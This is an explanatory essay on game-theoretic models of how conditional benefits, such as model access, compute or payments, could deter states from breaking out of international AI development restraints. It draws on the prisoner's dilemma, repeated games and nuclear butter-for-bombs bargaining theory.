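# Game-theoretic models of conditional benefits for deterring breakout from AI restraint

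## The bargain being modelled and the game theory it needs

A conditional benefit is a reward that one state supplies to another for as long as the second keeps a promise. In AI governance the promise is *restraint*, which means not developing or training AI beyond a set limit. In return, a *provider*, which may be one state or a coalition, gives the *recipient* something it values, such as access to advanced models, computing power, money or protection. *Breakout* occurs if the recipient later breaks its promise, openly or in secret, to gain a forbidden AI capability. The provider responds by ending the benefit, which is called *revocation*.

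Whether the prospect of revocation deters breakout depends on what the recipient expects to gain and lose over many years, and on what it expects the provider to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, offers a way to work this out. Such bargains over AI exist only as proposals so far, and this section describes one before turning to the theory.

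### One proposal in detail

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, released a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty aims to postpone, perhaps for decades, the creation of any AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

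The main limits apply to training and are based on the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of computer arithmetic, used to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would be free of oversight. Developers had already exceeded the ban's threshold by 2025, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

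*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, though most of these mark the point where regulation begins. One proposal in the review sets an outright prohibition at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times as high as MIRI's. The definition of breakout therefore varies a good deal between proposals, and so does the value of what a recipient gives up.

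The draft also restricts AI chips, the processors built for the parallel arithmetic that training and running models requires. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

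Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join because they come to fear the technology, and add that the coalition could encourage others with "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". According to their commentary, members could keep owning, buying and making AI chips under supervision. Outsiders could not buy them, and the coalition might also stop outsiders from renting chips over the internet or using members' models. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Access to AI infrastructure is thus conditional on membership, but the draft does not estimate what that access is worth to anyone, and it relies much more on inspection and force than on reward.

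### What a provider can offer, and what it can stop

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller list of possible benefits: development resources (computing power, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods), access to finished AI systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. Security guarantees, which the MIRI draft mentions, are a fourth kind. Deterrence depends most on whether the benefit is delivered over time and whether the provider can stop it.

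| Benefit | Does it flow over time? | Can the provider stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources: rented cloud computing | Yes | Yes, at once |
| Development resources: chips shipped to the recipient | No, one delivery gives years of use | Only by remote shut-off or by recovering them |
| Development resources: training for engineers | Yes, while the programme runs | Future teaching yes, acquired knowledge no |
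| Access: a model run on the provider's computers | Yes | Yes, at once |
| Access: an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download | No | No |
| Money: yearly payments or dividends | Yes | Yes, from the next payment |
| Money: a single lump sum | No | No |
| Security guarantee | Yes | Yes, by ending the promise |

Benefits within a category differ from each other more than the categories do. A government that promises "computing power" may mean rented capacity, which it can switch off within hours, or physical chips, which it may never recover. The table leaves out how long each benefit keeps its value after delivery and whether it helps the recipient build forbidden AI, both of which change the calculation.

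Most writers on benefit sharing have aims other than deterrence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, want fair access for countries that would otherwise go without, combined with controls on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues' report lists economic growth and technological self-determination as motives, along with a strategic motive, in which a provider ties access to compliance with safety protocols. Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of that report, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describes the strategic version as access that depends on adopting common governance frameworks. Only this version is a conditional benefit in the sense used here.

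To see how this bargain differs from similar ones, suppose a benefit is worth 10 a year to the recipient, whose position without any bargain counts as 0.

- With a **conditional benefit**, the recipient gets 10 in each year that it complies and 0 once the provider has caught it in a violation. Restraint earns it 10 a year.
- With **unconditional aid**, it gets 10 either way. The aid may do much good, but it gives no reason for restraint.
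- With a **one-off payment** of, say, 100 on signature, the recipient may be glad to sign. The next morning it has the 100 whether or not it complies.
- With a **sanction** of 10 a year for violators, a complying state stays at 0 and a violator falls to −10. The gap between complying and violating is as wide as with the conditional benefit, but the state has gained nothing by joining.
- With a **military threat**, the other side can destroy the forbidden capability as well as punish the attempt. The MIRI draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware behind a dangerous project.

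These distinctions are hard to draw in practice because they depend on what the recipient would have had without the bargain. Scher and colleagues count members' ability to possess chips without a protective response from other states as a positive incentive. A government that already owns chips could fairly describe the same clause as a threat that the coalition suspends while the government complies. Dependence has a similar effect. Clare and colleagues warn that a country that comes to rely on foreign AI gives its supplier a means of influence, and after some years a cut-off may hurt as much as any sanction would.

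### Why a single exchange fails

The simplest model of the bargain is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does best by not cooperating, though both would be better off if they both cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version about trade, in which two people each own a cap that the other would prefer. The AI bargain has the same form. Suppose the recipient's freedom to build frontier AI is worth 1 to the recipient, and the recipient's restraint is worth 3 to the provider. The provider's AI services are worth 1 to the provider if it keeps them to itself, and 3 to the recipient if it provides them. Each side can give up what it has or keep it. The resulting values are the *payoffs*, with the recipient's first in each cell.

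| | Provider delivers | Provider withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipient keeps restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Recipient breaks out** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the provider delivers, the recipient gets 3 from restraint and 4 from breakout. If the provider withholds, the recipient gets 0 from restraint and 1 from breakout. Breakout is better in both cases. The provider's payoffs have the same structure, so it withholds, and both get 1 when they could have had 3. That outcome is the game's only *equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

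AI rivalry may not have this structure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, where racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. The result depends on how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be compared with the prize for winning. If the fear is great enough, both pause in their own interest and need no added incentive. In another range, each would pause if it could trust the other to do so. If the fear is weak, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma falls within this range. In a lopsided case, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it.

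Inducements are most obviously useful in that lopsided case, where a leader that wants to stop could offer them to a follower that does not, although Roussel and colleagues do not model this. The prisoner's dilemma is still the right starting point because it assumes the hard version of the problem, where goodwill and shared fear are not enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts similarly, with two countries that both gain from a pause but are each tempted to advance in secret.

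### Repeated play, discounting and the grim trigger

The analysis changes if the two sides meet again, because a provider that renews model access each year can first check what the recipient did the year before. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites, where each side leaves the other's alone because it would lose its own in return. Such arrangements work only if both sides care enough about later rounds and think they are likely to happen, which political scientists call the shadow of the future.

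The *discount factor*, written δ, measures that shadow. It is the value today of one unit received next period, and it lies between 0 and 1. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the bargain will end. If a government values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's and sees a 90% chance that the arrangement survives the year, its δ is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. An approaching election in the provider's country can therefore lower the recipient's δ by making the arrangement less likely to survive, even if the recipient is just as patient as before.

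A discount factor δ converts a stream of benefits into a single present value. Let V be the present value of receiving 3 every year, starting now. This is 3 today plus the same stream starting a year later, so V = 3 + δV, which gives V = 3/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, V is 30. V is the *continuation value* of the bargain, the present value of what a state expects to receive from now on if the deal holds.

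Suppose that both players use the *grim trigger*: each cooperates until someone violates the bargain, and then neither ever cooperates again. With δ at 0.9, a recipient that complies can expect 30. One that breaks out gets 4 this year and 1 every year after, which is worth 4 + 9 = 13, so the recipient complies. If δ is only 0.2, compliance is worth 3.75 and breakout 4.25, so the recipient breaks out and the bargain collapses. With these payoffs, the two options are equal when δ is one third.

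The punishment is credible here because neither side has to act against its own interest to carry it out. Once each side expects the other to stop cooperating, the provider's best response is to withhold benefits and the recipient's is to break out. This also means that repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because permanent distrust is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, just as mutual racing remains one in Gan's model.

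The bargain also depends on neither side knowing which round will be the last. If both sides knew that it would end in year ten, neither would have anything to lose by cheating that year, so both would cheat. They would then have no reason to cooperate in year nine either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash drew this distinction in comments on a 1950 experiment in which two players played the dilemma a hundred times. Nash noted that the grim trigger is an equilibrium if the game goes on indefinitely, and that a fixed chance of ending has the same effect as a rate of interest. By this reasoning, the MIRI draft's lack of an expiry date counts in its favour.

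The grim trigger is a benchmark more than a recommendation. It is the harshest response available within the game, so if losing all future cooperation would not deter a recipient, no milder withdrawal of benefits will. It would be a very harsh policy, since one false alarm would end the bargain permanently. The matrix also simplifies breakout by giving the violator one extra unit, once, whereas a forbidden AI capability might benefit the violator for many years.

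### Commitment without a court

Suppose the provider and recipient try to settle everything in one exchange, and the recipient goes first by dismantling its data centres. The provider then gets a payoff of 3 if it delivers and 4 if it withholds, so it withholds. The recipient expects this and never dismantles anything, which leaves both with 1. Reversing the order doesn't help, because a recipient that already has its chips has the same reason to break out. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Spreading the exchange over time helps because each side always has something left to receive.

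Private companies solve the same problem with a contract, because a court can order the party in breach to pay. States have no court that they must obey. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto enforcement by the UN Security Council. Fearon therefore treats international cooperation as two problems in sequence. States first bargain over the terms, and must then enforce them without a government above them. The repeated prisoner's dilemma models only the enforcement stage.

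The MIRI draft shows how little an elaborate treaty changes this. Disputes go to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. It can demand more monitoring, require a violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend military action, but the member states would have to carry out all of these measures. The council acts by consensus, so either founding member could apparently block a ruling against itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in their notes on withdrawal, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons.

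Such a bargain therefore has to be self-enforcing, a standard Gan takes from Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties. At every date, keeping the agreement must be worth at least as much to each party as breaking it. Game theorists call this the *incentive constraint*. For the recipient, it compares the benefits still to come with everything that breakout would bring.

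## When continued benefits are worth more than breakout

The recipient's incentive constraint depends on the discount factor δ, the *benefit* b, and the *breakout gain* G. The benefit is the value to the recipient of one year's benefits. The breakout gain is the present value of everything breakout yields, minus its costs but before subtracting any lost benefits.

The simplest case is also the most favourable to deterrence. The provider notices a breakout at once, ends the benefits before delivering that year's share and never restores them, and no other supplier replaces them.

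### The basic constraint

A recipient that complies gets b this year and in every later year. As with the earlier stream of 3 a year, this is worth b/(1 − δ) today. A recipient that breaks out gets G and nothing more from the provider. Complying is worth at least as much as breaking out if

b/(1 − δ) ≥ G.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives the smallest yearly benefit that deters:

b ≥ G(1 − δ).

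If G is 100, the constraint gives these values:

| δ | Present value of 1 a year | Smallest b that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 |

These figures and those in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates for any country. The required benefit depends on the gap between δ and 1, so a small change in δ has a large effect when δ is close to 1. For example, the required benefit doubles when δ falls from 0.95 to 0.9.

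The right-hand side is what a state loses by delaying breakout for a year. If breakout is worth 100 today and δ is 0.9, a year's wait loses the state 10. The yearly benefit has to cover that loss, so in effect the provider compensates the state for each year of delay.

If immediate breakout is worth less to a recipient than permanent compliance, then collecting benefits for a few years before breaking out is also worth less. With b at 12 and δ at 0.9, permanent compliance is worth 120 and immediate breakout 100. Five years of compliance followed by breakout is worth about 108, and any other delay also gives a value between 100 and 120.

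The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section fits the same formula. Compliance there earned 3 a year and distrust earned 1, so b is 2. Breakout earned 4 in its first year, compared with 1 for distrust, so G is 3. The constraint then holds if δ is at least one third, as before. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, applies the standard textbook version of this threshold to states and companies developing advanced AI. A second inequality in Young's proof sketch is not equivalent, because it counts only one period of lost cooperation and would put the threshold at one half with the payoffs above.

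### What goes into δ

δ reflects both patience and the chance that the bargain survives, which depends on the government staying in office and the treaty lasting. Suppose a government values next year's benefits at 97% of this year's, has a 90% chance of still being in office, and sees a 95% chance that the treaty survives if the government stays in office. Its δ is 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.83, so deterring a breakout worth 100 requires a benefit of about 17 a year. If the bargain were certain to survive, 3 a year would be enough, so most of the benefit is needed to offset the risk that the bargain ends.

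Apart from elections, a treaty can end because of an unrelated dispute or because restraint no longer serves a purpose, for instance if a state outside the treaty builds the forbidden AI. Scher and colleagues intend the halt in the MIRI draft to end once AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Progress in safety research would bring that day closer, but the recipient would then expect benefits for a shorter time and have less reason to comply in the meantime.

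The effect of a government's own survival is less obvious, because a leader who loses office may also lose the gains from breakout. Suppose the chance of staying in office falls from 90% to 80% a year in the example above. If the gains arrive immediately, G stays at 100 and the required benefit rises from 17 to 26. If they instead arrive steadily each year and go to whoever governs, G falls to about 57 and the required benefit drops to 15. An insecure government is therefore harder to deter when breakout would bring a quick reward, such as a military advantage in a current crisis, but it may be easier to deter when the reward is economic and arrives slowly.

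δ also depends on the length of a period. A δ of 0.95 a year is about 0.996 a month, and the smallest monthly benefit is then 0.43, or just over 5 a year. Paying the same amount in smaller instalments does not by itself deter more.

### A known final date

As explained in the previous section, a known final year can unravel a bargain even if the benefit satisfies the basic constraint. Suppose a treaty runs for exactly 20 years, with b at 12, δ at 0.9 and G at 100, where G is the value of a head start that a violator can gain only while other states hold back. The constraint requires a benefit of only 10, so 12 looks sufficient.

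In year 20, however, complying earns 12 and breaking out earns 100. The provider would rather abandon the treaty before year 20 than let a state it supplies overtake it. That makes year 19 the last opportunity for a head start, and the same reasoning repeats for each earlier year, back to year 1. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches the same result for a race with a known number of rounds, in which both countries speed up in every round.

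An uncertain end weakens deterrence far less than a fixed one. A treaty with a 10% chance of ending each year lasts ten years on average. If patience is 0.95, its δ is 0.855 and it needs a benefit of 14.5 a year to deter breakout. A treaty that lasts exactly ten years needs a final benefit worth the full 100.

The unravelling has an exception that matters for AI. If the recipient could lawfully build the same capability after the treaty ends, for the same gain, it loses little by waiting. In year 20 it would compare a gain of 100 from breaking out now with a benefit of 12 now and a gain of 100 a year later, which is worth 12 + 90 = 102, so it would wait. A fixed end date is harmful when the gain from breakout depends on others' restraint, or when the provider is tempted to skip the last payments.

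An open-ended treaty can also come to have a known end date. If governments learn a year in advance that inspectors will declare AI development safe, each knows which year of restraint is the last.

### Where the reasoning comes from

Economists worked out this constraint to explain why people keep promises that no court enforces. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) described agreements in which each party decides for itself whether to continue. A party stops if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. In the notation used here, the recipient breaks out only if G exceeds b/(1 − δ). A chapter with the same title (Telser, 1987) opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler need not keep his word when doing so is against his interest. Telser adds that the parties must judge violations for themselves, and that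 the injured party can only end the agreement.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied the idea to product quality. In their model, buyers cannot judge a good before they buy it, so a firm can sell shoddy goods once at the price of good ones. Every buyer then hears of it and never returns. At the ordinary competitive price, losing these buyers does not deter cheating, because the price just covers cost and future sales would bring no profit. To keep the firm honest, buyers have to pay a premium above that price, and the present value of future premiums must exceed what the firm would gain by cheating.

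Klein and Leffler's condition is the same as the basic constraint. With an interest rate of r, a firm stays honest if its one-time gain from cheating is less than (1 + r)/r times its yearly profit from honest sales, and (1 + r)/r equals 1/(1 − δ) when δ is 1/(1 + r). At 5% interest the multiple is 21. Likewise, in an AI agreement, a benefit that only just covers the yearly cost of restraint leaves the recipient with nothing to lose by breaking out. In the constraint, b must therefore be the benefit minus that cost, unless G already includes the savings from ending restraint. Klein and Leffler note that Adam Smith had the same idea in 1776, when he observed that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workers because of the precious metals in their care.

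Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, made a similar argument about wages. An employer cannot watch its workers all the time, and a worker who could find an equally good job the next day would not fear dismissal. Employers therefore pay more than the work itself would require. For a worker with no prospect of another job and no unemployment pay, the lowest wage that prevents shirking is

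wage = e + e(r + s)/q,

where e is the cost of effort to the worker, r the interest rate, s the yearly rate at which workers leave for unrelated reasons, and q the yearly rate at which employers catch shirkers. If e is 10, r is 5%, s is 10% and q is 50%, the wage has to be 13, of which 3 is the premium. If s rises to 30%, the premium becomes 7. A worker who expects to leave soon has less reason to protect the job, just as a government that expects a treaty to collapse has less reason to protect its benefits.

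In this model, unemployed workers would accept less than the going wage, but employers refuse because nobody would believe a promise to work hard for it. A state might likewise offer restraint in return for unusually small benefits, which would give others reason to doubt its promise. Employers also dismiss shirkers instead of cutting their pay, since a worker on lower pay has even more reason to shirk. The same reasoning favours revoking a state's benefits entirely over permanently reducing them.

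The yearly benefit need not stay constant. In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Ray (2002) studied relationships in which only one party can go back on the current agreement. He found that efficient arrangements eventually move towards the terms that party likes best, because the promise of better terms later can keep it to the agreement now. With δ at 0.9 and G at 100, for example, a provider could offer 4 in the first year and 10.7 in each later year and deter about as well as with a steady 10, provided the recipient believed the later payments would come.

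### Possible, but not assured

Even when a benefit satisfies the constraint, mutual distrust remains an equilibrium, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain many patterns of behaviour in a repeated game. In a Fortune essay (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare AI competition to a stag hunt, in which two hunters catch a stag if they work together and a rabbit each if they do not. Neither hunter wants to wait for the stag alone. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

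The larger the benefit, the less confident the recipient needs to be that the provider will deliver. Suppose the recipient thinks the provider may never deliver, and that it would find this out after one year of restraint. It could then break out, with a gain worth 90 in today's terms if G is 100 and δ is 0.9. A benefit of exactly 10 persuades it to comply only if it is certain that the provider will deliver. With a benefit of 11, it needs to think delivery is at least 50% likely, and with 15, about 17% is enough. Offering more than the minimum therefore gives some protection against distrust. The constraint is most reliable for identifying benefits that are too small, since a benefit below the minimum cannot by itself deter even a recipient that fully trusts the provider.

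Breakout might also end the game. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, as a one-time event with no further rounds. A state that wins permanent dominance would no longer care about a foreign supplier's cloud services. The constraint can still describe this case, but the provider may have nothing valuable enough to satisfy it. If G is 10,000 and δ is 0.9, the benefit must be worth at least 1,000 a year.

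Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) give an example of the problem in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In their evolutionary model, developers tend to copy others who are doing better rather than calculate the best strategy. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a disaster in which they lose everything. In the main example, the race lasts about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000, or 100 per round, while the whole market for AI products is worth only 4 per round. Developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move do not make safety more common, although this kind of reciprocity sustains cooperation in many other repeated games. Adding a chance that unsafe developers are caught and lose a round's income does not change the results either. The income earned during the race hardly matters because it is so small compared with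 the prize.

Some writers doubt that AI offers such a prize. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If so, a violator would still face rivals able to hurt it. A Lawfare essay points out that AI knowledge spreads to rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. If rivals catch up, a violator still has reason to care about its dealings with them. Both arguments give reason to expect a finite G, but neither shows that G is small enough for a provider to match or that it will stay the same as AI improves.

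Governments may not calculate like this. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know all the payoffs and assess the risks the same way, and they list both assumptions among their model's limitations. Real cabinets contain factions, and their members may care about prestige or about keeping the country's word. The constraint can include these motives as a higher or lower G, but G then becomes harder for a provider to estimate. The formula is more reliable for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. For example, a government that expects the treaty to fail by spring can see next year's model access as a weaker reason to comply without computing a present value.

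### Do states need an inducement at all?

If restraint already serves each state's interests, a provider has no reason to reward it. A model by Abraham and colleagues, published by the American research organisation RAND, helps show when this is the case. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

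With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.2, a country can expect the following:

| What happens | Low risk (c = 10) | High risk (c = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| It stays at baseline while the other accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

At the lower risk, each country prefers to accelerate regardless of what the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At the higher risk, each country prefers to stay at baseline if the other does, and to accelerate if the other accelerates. The dividing line is (0.5 − x)(A − B) = c, which is 24 in this example. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China will race if both think the prize outweighs the danger, and that cooperation becomes stable if both come to think the danger outweighs the prize and each can verify what the other is doing.

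In their repeated version, the need for payment depends on how near AGI is. Both countries play grim trigger, so cheating is punished with permanent acceleration. The figures here are for the low-risk case and ignore any income before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, cooperation is worth 60 and cheating only 52.4, because cheating leads both countries into a more dangerous race. Cooperation fails once the chance exceeds about 42%. At 50%, cheating is worth 62, and a conditional benefit of a little over 2 per round, paid until AGI arrives, would restore cooperation. The same two countries might therefore need no inducement while AGI seems distant and a modest one as it approaches. The model holds the chance of arrival constant, so it does not capture what happens when both countries expect that chance to rise.

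*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) adds that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. In the RAND model, mutual restraint is the rational choice if c is above the dividing line and each country trusts the other to hold back. The countries then need inspection and reassurance, and a yearly payment would add little.

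It is harder to make restraint a country's best choice when its rival is racing. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's acceleration creates the whole danger, so the other gains no safety by holding back alone. They suggest that later work relax this assumption. In the example, if the first and second racers each added more than 24 to the cost of catastrophe, each country would hold back whatever the other did. Game theory cannot determine whether racing is that dangerous, because the answer depends on facts about AI.

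In Han and colleagues' model, too, incentives are useful only within a limited range of risk. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the dilemma appears only when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range developers choose safety anyway, and below it everyone does better by taking the risk. Within it, punishing unsafe developers usually works at least as well as rewarding safe ones. Rewards have an advantage when nobody knows the level of risk, because they do not slow development that is already safe enough. But developers who provide the rewards do worse than safe developers who leave that to others, which could be a problem for any coalition of providers. The incentives in this model change how fast rivals can work, so the comparison does not apply directly to benefits such as money or model access.

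Two countries may also be far apart in the race. A separate Lawfare essay argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because it preserves the existing balance of power. A truce that preserves a large lead is less attractive to the country behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to "throttle" China to get a mutual deal.

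An inducement is the other way to move a reluctant follower. Suppose the leader believes the high risk estimate in the table and the follower believes the low one. The leader will stay at baseline as long as the follower does, but the follower can gain 14 by accelerating alone. A conditional benefit worth at least 14 to the follower would remove that incentive. Mutual restraint is worth 40 more to the leader than a race, so the leader could provide a benefit of 14 and still be better off, if it gives up about as much as the follower gains.

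## How much must be offered, and why bargaining can fail

The incentive constraint determines which offers a recipient would honour after accepting them. Whether the two sides agree on one of those offers also depends on how much the provider is willing to give. Under its *participation constraint*, the provider will join only if the bargain is worth at least as much to it as no bargain. The *bargaining range* runs from the least the recipient will accept to the most the provider will give.

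In the previous section's last example, the range of offers both sides would accept ran from the 14 the follower needed to the 40 the leader stood to gain from mutual restraint. For yearly benefits, let H be the present value of what the provider loses if the recipient breaks out. The provider will provide at most H(1 − δ) a year and the recipient needs at least G(1 − δ), so a range exists if H is greater than G. This assumes that the provider gives up as much by supplying a benefit as the recipient gains from it. The provider may give up less than that if the benefit is access to a model it has already trained, which widens the range.

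Most of the theory comes from work on nuclear weapons, because established powers have often tried to pay other states not to build them.

### Concessions in exchange for not building

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) examines whether such deals can last. The project began as an attempt to prove that they could not, according to the acknowledgments in Spaniel's book *Bargaining over the Bomb*.

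In outline, the provider makes an offer in each period, and the recipient either accepts it or starts to build a weapon. The provider can see this work and may start a preventive war before the weapon is ready. If the provider doesn't attack, the recipient gets the weapon and can demand better terms in every later dispute.

Suppose the weapon would let the recipient extract an extra 20 a year from the provider, starting the year after it builds. With δ at 0.9, this is worth 180 to the recipient today and costs the provider the same amount. Three outcomes are possible:

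| Cost of a preventive war to the provider | Cost of building to the recipient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | The provider would rather fight than lose 180, so the recipient does not dare to build and gets nothing |
| 250 | 200 | Building costs more than it yields, so the recipient does not build and gets nothing |
| 250 | 100 | The recipient would build, so the provider pays it not to |

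In the case with payment, G is 180 − 100 = 80, so the recipient needs at least 8 a year. The provider would pay up to 18. The difference of 10 is the building cost of 100 expressed as a yearly sum. An agreement saves that cost, and the two sides divide the saving. In Spaniel's model, the provider makes its offer immediately and the recipient accepts immediately.

If the recipient took the money and built anyway, it would bear the cost of building and lose the payments. The provider would save 80 if it stopped paying, but it would lose 180 because the recipient would then build. The recipient's unused ability to build therefore gives the provider a reason to keep paying.

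The recipient can demand more if building is cheap. It needs 13 a year at a building cost of 50, but at a cost of zero it would need 18, which is the provider's entire loss, so the provider would gain nothing by paying. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) says the cost must be "small enough to be bearable but large enough to be unattractive". The essay counts Libya, South Korea and Australia among the successful cases, but treats these deals as only one of several reasons why so few states have nuclear weapons.

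### Two sources of failure

Spaniel's talk *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016) gives two main explanations for why a state would build the weapon even when a deal would leave both sides better off.

One reason bargaining can fail is that the recipient expects to lose its ability to build. Suppose it can build this year but not next year, perhaps because its equipment is wearing out. It knows the provider will stop paying once the threat has gone, so a promise of 8 a year is worth only the first payment of 8. Building is worth 80, so it builds. The provider would rather pay 80 at once than lose 180, but a single large payment faces the commitment problem described earlier, whichever side acts first.

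An AI treaty could itself create this problem. A recipient that dismantles its large clusters and lets its engineers leave becomes less able to break out, and so loses leverage over the provider. It might insist on keeping some capacity, such as chips in sealed storage, as security against non-payment. The provider would have to weigh the reassurance this gives the recipient against the risk that the recipient could break out sooner.

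The other explanation is uncertainty, either about the recipient's ability to build or about what it has already done. Suppose the provider thinks it equally likely that building would cost the recipient 60 or 160. A recipient with the low cost needs 12 a year to refrain from building, and one with the high cost needs only 2. Either would accept an offer of 12. An offer of 2 has a 50% chance of being refused, which leads to breakout and costs the provider the equivalent of 18 a year. Offering 2 therefore costs the provider 10 a year on average, which is less than 12, so it makes the low offer and accepts a 50% risk of breakout. It would offer 12 only if it thought the low building cost was more than 62.5% likely. Bargaining can thus fail even though the provider would pay either recipient enough if it knew that recipient's building cost.

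Suspicion about past activity has a similar effect. Suppose the provider thinks there is a 60% chance that the recipient that needs 8 a year has already built the weapon in secret. A payment then has only a 40% chance of preventing anything, so the most the provider will pay falls from 18 to 7.2. That is less than the recipient needs, so even an innocent recipient gets no acceptable offer and has a reason to start building. In AI, the same suspicion could arise about a hidden training run.

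Spaniel adds that a higher cost of building can leave both sides better off, including the state that might build. If building in secret would be very expensive for a state, the provider suspects it less and has more reason to make a deal with it.

### When progress is hard to see

A provider may know that a programme exists but not how far it has advanced. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this situation. The programme must pass through stages of random length, and the other state gets occasional intelligence about its progress. Without a deal, that state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks.

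Suppose a weapons programme has two stages, with a 30% chance each year of completing the first and a 10% chance of completing the second. If a year passes with no intelligence and no sign of a finished weapon, the chance that the programme has reached the second stage is 28%. It rises to 60% after three such years and 94% after ten. A provider can reasonably go to war on such an estimate and then discover that the programme never left the first stage.

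Bas and Coe warn that delaying a programme or monitoring it better may encourage proliferation. A provider that expects a slow programme or good warning can wait longer before acting, and the programme may succeed in the meantime.

*Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), a later paper by the same two political scientists, finds that deals to stop a programme are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other state believes the programme is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous because the recipient is giving up more. But it is easier to enforce, since the punishment for cheating is an immediate attack rather than sanctions.

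A recipient may refuse an early deal if it expects a better one later. Suppose an early deal is worth 80 to the recipient and a late one 150. The programme costs 5 a year to run and has a 30% chance each year of reaching the late stage. If the discount factor δ is 0.9 and the recipient expects no attack before then, continuing is worth about 96, so it refuses the 80. The provider could raise its early offer or announce that no better offer will follow, but the announcement is hard to believe because a provider facing an almost finished weapon may well prefer a generous deal to a war. Bas and Coe report that the historical record of nuclear deals supports their predictions.

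They also conclude that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without it, whereas in Spaniel's model the provider offers benefits precisely when it would not fight. The difference probably comes from the cost of building. In Spaniel's model, the two sides share the money saved by not building. If a programme costs almost nothing, they can share only what they save by avoiding conflict. So for AI, it matters whether breakout is expensive for the recipient or pays for itself.

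### Paying for feigned ambitions

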